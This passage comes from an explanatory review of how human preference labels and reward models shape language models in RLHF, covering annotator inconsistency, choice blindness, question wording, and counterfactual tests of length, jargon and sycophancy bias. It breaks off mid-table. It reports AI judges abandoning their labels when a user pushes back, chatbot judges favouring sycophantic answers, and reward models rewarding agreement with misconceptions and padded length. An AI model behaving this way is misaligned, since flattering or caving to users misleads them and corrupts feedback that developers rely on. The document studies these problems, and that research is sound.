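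The 57% figure covers only these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because they were inconsistent. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The classification also rests on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another. But the scores would look the same if an annotator had judged a greeting first for politeness and later for usefulness.

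### Whether inconsistency changes the result

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error, the two halves would have given the same scores on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

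The removed annotators may not have been worse judges. Somebody who gives nearly every prompt a score between 95 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, but somebody who considers most prompts moderately harmful can. The filter could therefore remove moderate opinions along with careless ones. The result shows that the verdict depends on whose labels count, but it doesn't establish which verdict is right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found no simple way to screen people in advance, since demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

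One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that better statistics could solve the problem, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each question is. They reply that such models treat all failures as noise that differs only in amount, even though the failures need different remedies. A developer should discard or give less weight to scores for greetings, reword a question whose wording sways people, and fix an interface that confuses them. I find this persuasive as advice on collecting data, but a richer statistical model could also represent a consistent bias if the developer had some independent evidence of its direction.

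Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies aren't just due to inattention, because they remain among annotators who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently, and they vary with the wording and type of content. They also argue that repeating questions need not be too expensive, since a small set of repeated items would already be informative. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers use more rewards that a program can check, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on it.

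The hardest objection to answer is that current methods work well enough because most errors average out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors don't average out, but concede that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models. Non-attitudes that don't lean in a common direction are probably the least harmful kind, because they mostly push the reward gap between two greetings towards zero. Some errors also disappear because RLHF usually relies on comparisons instead of scores. An annotator who marks everything 20 points lower on a bad day still ranks the answers in the same order.

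Consistent labels can still be a poor measurement. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could give the same labels whenever a test was repeated, but a developer who averaged their labels would be mixing answers to three different questions. To detect this, the developer would have to interview the annotators or compare patterns of answers between groups.

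### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public RLHF dataset. After each of ten choices, a page showed them a response they had supposedly picked and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the ten pages, it was the response they had rejected.

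Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. On the question of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, one participant chose the answer that connected the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

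Missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was mistaken. Participants made that choice with both responses in front of them, but the later page showed only one, without its original label. They may have had a good reason for their choice and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the website to show the right one. An annotation platform normally saves the label at the moment of choice, so later confusion can't alter it. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation matched the response the person had chosen, not the one shown. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to match either response.

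In the remaining 21% of cases, people justified a choice they hadn't made by citing details of the response they had rejected. Developers who ask annotators for reasons should therefore be careful about assuming those reasons caused the choice. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This result is less striking, but it is more worrying for the labels themselves.

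Since developers often replace annotators with AI models, Wu tried a similar test on fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models could look back at their earlier reasons. When their first reply contained only a choice, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

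Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, then said the other response was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid data for this condition, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. An AI judge that labels each pair once, without being shown anyone's opinion, isn't subject to this effect. But a developer who asks it to double-check a label could easily change the label by revealing which answer they expect.

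### Errors that a standard check misses

In Wu's third experiment, described earlier, reversing about 16% of the training labels at random halved the average score gap in the smaller of two reward models. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the annotator's choice the higher score. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

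The choice formula explains how this can happen. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which with β = 1 gives a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39. If the developer accidentally reverses 20% of the labels, A is marked as preferred in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, and the gap falls to 0.75. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks the order does not detect the error. During training, however, the smaller gap has less influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

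To see the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The model trained with half of its labels reversed picked responses no better than random ones. This was inevitable, because reversing half of the labels at random removes all information about the original preferences. But that model's own scores rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

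Wu presents the swap study and the reversed-label experiment as parts of one problem. The reversed-label experiment shows what would happen if a given share of labels were wrong, but the swap study doesn't measure that share in real data, and the real share certainly isn't 91%.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Even a perfectly stable choice needs interpretation. When people compare short clips of a robot or a game, as they did in the first experiments with deep learning, they may judge what happened in the clip or how well the player acted. The standard assumption is that they judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that they judge by regret, here the player's shortfall from the best possible play:

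regret = best total from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total from the end of the clip)

This version of the formula applies when actions have predictable results. Suppose a delivery vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. It starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45. Two clips show two moves each. On route A the vehicle drives straight towards the destination. On route B it drives directly away from it and picks up a coin, but the detour loses more points than the coin gains.

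| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | −2 | −1 |
| Moves still needed | 3 | 7 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 |

If people follow the choice formula with β = 1, 73% will choose route B if they judge by partial return, and 95% will choose route A if they judge by regret. Most readers probably prefer A. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first car has the higher partial return, because the clip ends before it hits the wall.

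Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game of this kind, asked them to compare clips and found that regret predicted their choices better than partial return. Policies trained on the assumption that people judge by regret also tended to perform better. If people do judge by regret, then in theory unlimited comparisons identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour, because the best possible play always has zero regret and anything else has more. Choices based on partial return don't always identify such a reward, for example when people make no random errors.

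The regret rule makes its own demanding assumption, that people recognise a good decision when they see one. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when the annotator lacks expertise. The rule also assumes that people ignore luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a bad decision with a good outcome, and an annotator might judge it by either.

If people judge by regret and the developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" will measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. In the delivery game, a move towards the destination would score 0 and a move away from it −2, although the true reward for either move is −1. These scores identify the right move on this map, but they could be wrong on another map where a wall blocks the direct route, because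 they describe good driving on the old map rather than what the person values.

The two rules agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions, so the distinction has mattered little for ordinary chatbots. It should matter more for models that do long, multi-step tasks, if annotators judge only part of the work.

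### Changing the answer by changing the question

Developers could try to get people to follow the rule that their algorithm assumes, instead of finding the rule that people already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every participant how many points each event was worth, so that everyone had the same goal. In one experiment, they displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two and had them practise using it, then tested them in a follow-up with a different game, which involved a spaceship.

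The simplest experiment changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group which path they preferred. To encourage judgement by partial return, they asked a second group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage judgement by regret, they asked a third group, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | People per group | Choices closer to partial return | Choices closer to regret |
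|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

Training people to use regret may have failed to carry over because the calculation is tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less to gain, because in the spaceship game untrained people's judgments already matched the regret rule better than the judgments of people trained to use partial return matched the partial return rule. This supports the earlier finding that regret is closer to how people naturally judge routes.

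In most of the experiments, the changed labels also led to better policies. An exception was training people to use partial return in the same game, which made their choices fit the assumed rule much better, but the reward learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical weakness of partial return, so getting people to follow an assumed rule helps only if the rule is a good one.

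Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. People's choices instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The groups in these experiments were small, and the tests treated each label as a separate observation though each person supplied many. The significance levels therefore probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, especially for rewording.

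Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express what they want without changing what they want. That is true in the game, because the researchers decided what a coin was worth. Language tasks have no such preset values. If a developer replaces "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer is more honest?", annotators may choose differently because the new question is about something else.

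Survey researchers have long dealt with this problem. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, since it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, since it determines what a model may say. They find that it falls short of established survey standards. Developers often don't establish that a question measures what they intend, or define the population their annotators should represent. As content moderation, RLHF builds rules into the data before anyone gives an opinion, because the instructions tell annotators what a good answer is. InstructGPT's instructions, for example, told them to reward humility.

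### Beliefs about what the model can do

A choice between two routes can also depend on who will be driving. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a short road along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safer road inland. The short road is the better choice for an expert but not for a driver who makes mistakes. The regret rule assumes perfect driving after the clip ends. The paper replaces it with a rule in which people judge each action by how well they believe the system will act once it is trained.

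The simulations varied how often a system moved at random and how often the simulated annotator believed it would. Accurate beliefs usually led to better scores. When the system made half of its moves at random, the average score was −7.36 if the annotator believed the correct rate. It was −8.45 if the annotator assumed the system never moved at random, because the policy learned to walk near cliffs. Correct beliefs were also best for systems that made none or 30% of their moves at random. For a system with 10% random moves, however, the correct belief gave only 1.47, while assuming no random moves gave 3.11.

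To test whether real people's beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car handling traffic well and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing into obstacles. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pairing a faster clip with a more cautious one. Each group had 46 people after attention checks and the random removal of a few participants to equalise the groups.

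People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on less certain answers is unknown.

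The crash video may have made people more nervous about driving in general instead of changing their opinion of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check by asking which skills the car still needed to learn, and the people who had seen it crash wrote more worried answers. This supports their explanation that the video changed people's opinion of the car, but a nervous person would probably also list more skills.

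If the explanation is right, a change in labels isn't necessarily a mistake. It is sensible to want a car that drives poorly to stay away from cliffs, but that preference may no longer apply once the car improves, and an old label doesn't record how capable the annotator thought the car was. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing annotators how the current system behaves. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a company that hid the failures could use the same method to get the labels it wanted.

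Working conditions might also affect labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that contractors who screen disturbing material are still under strain from it when they later compare chatbot answers. This is an untested hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from the screening work. Developers could test it by giving the same people the same comparisons before and after a difficult shift.

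### People who know they are teaching an AI

Annotators know that their choices will train a model, and this knowledge alone can change what they choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Neither gets anything after a rejection, so a player who turns down $1 because the split is unfair gives up that dollar.

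In five experiments, participants responded to proposals from people or from an AI. Some of them knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals, and they changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. According to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool thinks participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences for the AI. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, WashU Arts & Sciences reports, but they were playing for only a few dollars. People might be less willing to pay for fairness when more is at stake.

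Which behaviour shows what people want depends on what the developer needs to know. A model trained on these responses would mispredict how often people reject low offers when no AI is learning from them. But a developer who wants to know what offers an AI should make may get better evidence from people who know they are teaching it, because their choices resemble votes on how the AI should behave. RLHF is closer to this second case, because its purpose is to decide how a model should behave, not to predict how annotators would behave in its place.

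Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept responding as they had during the training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback measures a fixed preference. The researchers interpret it as a habit, which would mean that giving feedback changed the behaviour it was supposed to record.

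### From unstable labels to deployed models

These experiments show directly that people's judgements can be unstable and affected by context, but none traced the effect of real people's unstable labels on a deployed language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest by training policies on labels they had influenced, but only in small games. Wu reversed labels artificially, and the policies in Dandekar and colleagues' simulations learned from simulated annotators. Harm to a chatbot is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one where many annotators lean the same way. The size of any harm depends on how many labels are affected, how good the starting model is and how hard the developer optimises.

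In a more direct test, the same annotators would compare the same answers under two different wordings. Researchers would then train a language model on each set of labels and check both models on questions with known answers. A company could do this with its own annotators, but outsiders would find it much harder to assess an existing product. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public documents on RLHF from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosures about it are not sufficient for a meaningful evaluation of deployed systems.

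## Tests of what reward models have learned

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's preference labels, but anyone can download a public reward model and give it answers to score. Comparing the scores of two ordinary answers reveals little about what the model rewards, because the answers differ in many ways. In counterfactual testing, a researcher changes one feature of an answer but not its content, so any change in the score comes from that feature.

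Suppose a user asks for the hottest planet, and a reward model scores two answers. The first, "It's Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat," scores 1.2. The second adds "What a sharp question!" to the front and scores 1.9, so the flattery raises the score by 0.7. By the choice formula with β = 1, the model predicts that 67% of annotators would choose the flattering version. If we show both answers to 100 people and only 45 choose the flattering one, the reward model has a bias toward flattery that doesn't appear in these people's choices.

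The flattery also made the answer four words longer, so a careful tester would try a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is the answer." If that raises the score by 0.5, flattery accounts for only 0.2 of the increase. Many studies report only how often the version with the feature scores higher, which doesn't show the size of the effect. If flattery added 0.1 to every answer's score, the flattering version would score higher in every comparison, even though the formula would predict that only 52% of annotators prefer it.

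### Five features tested on models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers.

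GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because a model rewriting a text also changes things nobody asked it to change, such as small grammatical errors. Both versions had been rewritten, so many of these changes should cancel out.

Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online participants made these judgments, except for those about vagueness, which the researchers made themselves because they required expertise.

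| Feature added | Share of pairs in which reward models scored it higher | Share in which most people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

The results for length and jargon matter most here. Most people preferred the shorter answer, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. Counting wins can exaggerate a slight preference but can't reverse it, so a reward model can have a bias that people judging the same answers don't.

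Reward models were worse than people on only some features. Both favoured lists, and the reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. When used as judges, the chatbots Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with AI judges could therefore add sycophancy that the annotators would not have rewarded.

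People and reward models can also favor a feature at similar rates but disagree about particular answers. Each chose the sycophantic version about half the time, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. Two unrelated sets of choices would disagree on about 50%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by scoring each pair 1 if all three people agreed and two thirds if only two did. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. The majority verdict on a single pair is therefore unreliable, and even a perfect model of the average person would often contradict it. But random votes would pull the overall rate towards 50%,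 so people may dislike padding more than the 33.7% figure suggests.

The vagueness result is harder to interpret because making an answer vaguer also changes its content. A vague answer touches on many topics, while a specific one explains a few. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is also a list of headed points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Part of the apparent preference for vagueness could therefore be a preference for lists.

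### Tracing the gap to the training labels

All four reward models learned from the same public collection of preference labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer was a list, the list was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

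That can't be the whole explanation for jargon. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, but people who saw the same answer with and without it clearly didn't. One likely reason is that jargon usually comes with expertise. Suppose annotators don't care about jargon but choose the more expert answer 80% of the time, and that answer has more jargon in three quarters of the pairs. The answer with more jargon then wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. A reward model that can't detect expertise will fit these labels best by giving jargon a reward of 0.62.

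A reward model's errors can therefore have at least three origins:

- Copied errors are mistakes that the annotators make too.
- Exaggerated errors start as a slight leaning among annotators, which becomes stronger when developers fit the model.
- Artefacts have no counterpart in the annotators' preferences. They come from coincidences in the data or from the model itself.

To tell a copied preference from an artefact, a researcher needs the training labels, the reward model's scores on controlled pairs and the annotators' own choices on those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had all three kinds of data, but different people supplied the labels and judged the test pairs. If the original annotators liked long answers more than the test participants did, some of the apparent artefact was copied from them.

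### Errors that annotators make themselves

The clearest evidence of an error that a reward model could copy concerns confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer with either authority or caution. Online workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The figures from both checks exclude refusals to answer.

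| Style of answer | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but workers marked fewer than a third as many in them. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so tone wasn't the only difference. Still, workers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers found in the cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

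In a study by Hosking and colleagues, a separate group of annotators rated the overall quality of answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. A reward model that fitted such ratings perfectly would reward a confident tone. The researchers suspected that RLHF had made Llama 2 more assertive than its quality justified, but they compared it with models that differed in other ways too. Their analysis covers the annotators' biases but not any that a reward model might add.

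In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a formula that used these features to predict which answer the human rater had preferred. The formula was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

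No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The formula shows which features were associated with the labels, but not whether annotators chose answers because of them. Agreement, for instance, may have been common in answers that were good for some other reason.

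In a second test, Sharma and colleagues compared people with the reward model used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and set persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People who couldn't look anything up also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model's errors on hard misconceptions therefore seem to be at least partly copied from people's judgments.

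Choosing answers by the reward model's scores produced less sycophancy when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. Some of the sycophancy therefore came from the model's estimate of what the user wanted, rather than from an inability to distinguish true answers from false ones.

A larger study of human labels has since weakened the claim that annotators simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The two answers in a pair often tied on agreeableness. When they differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

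Agreement was often appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a true fact. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who the annotators were and the instructions they received. They also point out that annotators can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The resulting sycophancy is then an artefact rather than a result of annotator error.

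### A liking for typical text

People also tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason chatbots often repeat themselves, such as by telling the same joke about coffee every time. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and used a base model to measure how probable each answer was. Raters found the more probable answers more helpful, and the result held with two base models.

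To see how this affects a policy, suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. The best policy is then

new probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + α/λ) × exp(true quality / λ)

If α is 0.2 and λ, the penalty strength, is 0.1, the exponent is 3. If two jokes are equally good but one was twice as likely as the other before training, it becomes eight times as likely afterwards. The output narrows even if the reward model copies the preference accurately, without exaggerating it.

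*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 and 0.65 for the two base models, but these values shouldn't be put directly into the formula, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical text may be justified.

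The theory also doesn't explain every loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that found supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity while DPO reduced it, which fits the theory. But it also cites researchers who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and people named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, an explanation that doesn't require annotators to prefer such stories.

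### How a slight liking for length grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined answer length in three datasets. The first contained human judgements of answers to general questions, the second used votes on a technical forum, and the third had no human labels, because a language model had written "good" and "bad" answers as instructed. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. Among several answers to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

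These correlations show that the models relied on length at the expense of other features. The reward model for the human judgements predicted only 61.5% of labels correctly, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. The correlations don't by themselves prove that the models overstate how much people like length. A reward model that had learned only that people choose the longer answer 56% of the time would give length a tiny reward, but its scores would still correlate perfectly with length.

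Singhal and colleagues found a likely cause by following the reward models through training. The models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they classified with confidence mostly followed the rule that longer is better. Their confident errors usually came from following that rule. Correcting the imbalance in the data removed the correlation in the first two datasets, although accuracy fell to 52.6% and 61.9%. In the dataset without human labels, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, and annotators' taste could not have caused it.

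Further training made the answers longer. For the general questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. They also trained policies that were rewarded only for reaching a target length. On general questions, these policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and ordinary RLHF policies did so in 58%. On the artificial dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were AI models used in place of people, and may also have been biased toward longer answers.

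A preference for length can thus fall into any of the three classes. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive, a preference that a reward model could copy. The dominance of length over other features is best described as exaggeration in the human-labelled dataset, but it is an artefact in the artificial one. The preference for padding that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in models but not in people is probably also an artefact.

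### Which studies can tell the errors apart

Newer audits cover more biases but often don't compare reward models with people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models that would otherwise score the correct answer higher switch to a wrong one when the user suggests it. On multiple-choice arithmetic, five models switched between 25% and 87% of the time. Without human choices on the same questions, we can't say whether they learned this from annotators. But two models from the same series, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, switched 60% and 25% of the time. If they learned from the same labels, the difference can't come from the annotators.

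*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with features such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A high score for bold text could reflect human taste, a coincidence in the data or both.

| Study | What it compared | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Workers and careful checkers | Finds human errors, but not whether a reward model copies them |
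| Sharma and colleagues | Features and labels; people and one reward model on misconceptions | Copied errors from the rest, in the misconception test only |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Human labels on warranted and unwarranted agreement | Finds the leaning in the labels, but not what fitting does to it |
| *Verbalized Sampling* | Human ratings and base-model probabilities | Finds a human leaning, but not whether fitting exaggerates it |
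| Singhal and colleagues | Training labels and reward models | Leanings in the data from effects of fitting, but not from what people want |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Training labels, reward models and new annotators | All three classes, if the new annotators resemble the old ones |
| *One Bias After Another* | Reward models only | None of them |

### Whether targeted repairs work

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the preference for the other one. They then trained the reward models further on between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

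| Feature | How often it scored higher | Disagreement with most people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models. For the other three features, the changes in disagreement are small enough to be due to chance. It makes sense that lists and sycophancy didn't improve, since the reward models hadn't favoured them more than people did, and the new pairs only trained the models to score them lower. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites from the same kind of instructions, so the repair may work less well on naturally occurring jargon.

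A better target is the unwarranted use of a feature, as in the *BiasReducer* (2026) audit, which counts agreement, confidence or length as a fault only when the request or the evidence doesn't justify it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first searches for biases and finds six potential ones that are more specific than "length" or "confidence". It then builds training pairs much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Training on these pairs improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance.

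Better test results don't guarantee a better policy. Wu's reversed labels barely affected the results of ordinary accuracy tests, so those tests miss a good deal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a more general limit for repairs that target one bias, using four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, the repair and the results on every standard test are identical in all four, but the repair improves the trained policy in some and makes it worse in others.

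Suppose a repair has removed the reward for length, but the reward model still gives one extra point for useless bold text, and λ is 0.25. By the policy formula, a policy that uses bold text in one answer in a million before training will use it in about 55 in a million afterward, while one that starts at 20% will end up at 93%. A test that scores the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases.

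## Psychological tests of language models before and after fine-tuning

Reward models can have biases that annotators lack, and optimisation can turn a small bias into a large one, so researchers need to test the trained policy directly. They now give language models the kinds of problems that psychologists devised to expose particular human errors. If a base model avoids a human mistake and its fine-tuned version makes it, fine-tuning is the likely cause. Attributing the mistake to human feedback in particular is harder, because developers usually train a model to follow instructions before they train it on preferences, and seldom release the version in between.

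### Three problems on which people err

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. Now add Brand 3, which also has a rating of 60 but costs $438. Nobody should buy it, because Brand 2 is just as good and cheaper. Yet adding such an option, called a decoy, draws people from Brand 1 to Brand 2. No fixed ranking of the phones can explain a buyer who picks Brand 1 when there are two phones and Brand 2 when there are three. Sen's dinner guest also chose differently when the options changed, but had a reason to, unlike the buyer.

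*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests language models with the certainty problem and two others. The certainty problem has two choices. The first is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second multiplies both probabilities by four, so it is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the chance of $4,000 in one choice should prefer it in both. A cautious person can consistently take the $3,000 option both times, but many people take the chance of $4,000 only when neither prize is certain.

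The remaining problem tests logic with arguments such as "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent." This argument is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be rubies, but people tend to accept it because they believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. To measure it, the researchers compared such arguments with ones of the same form about invented things called "zint" and "thade".

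They scored each bias by subtraction. If a model chooses Brand 2 in 45% of cases without the decoy and 65% with it, its score is 0.20. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the direction humans show, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means the model's choices shifted in the opposite direction.

### An early finding that fine-tuning adds biases

The table shows the scores for two families of models. Instruction tuning trains a base model to imitate examples of good responses, such as the answers contractors wrote for InstructGPT.

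| Test | GPT-3, base | GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | GPT-3.5, with RLHF too | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
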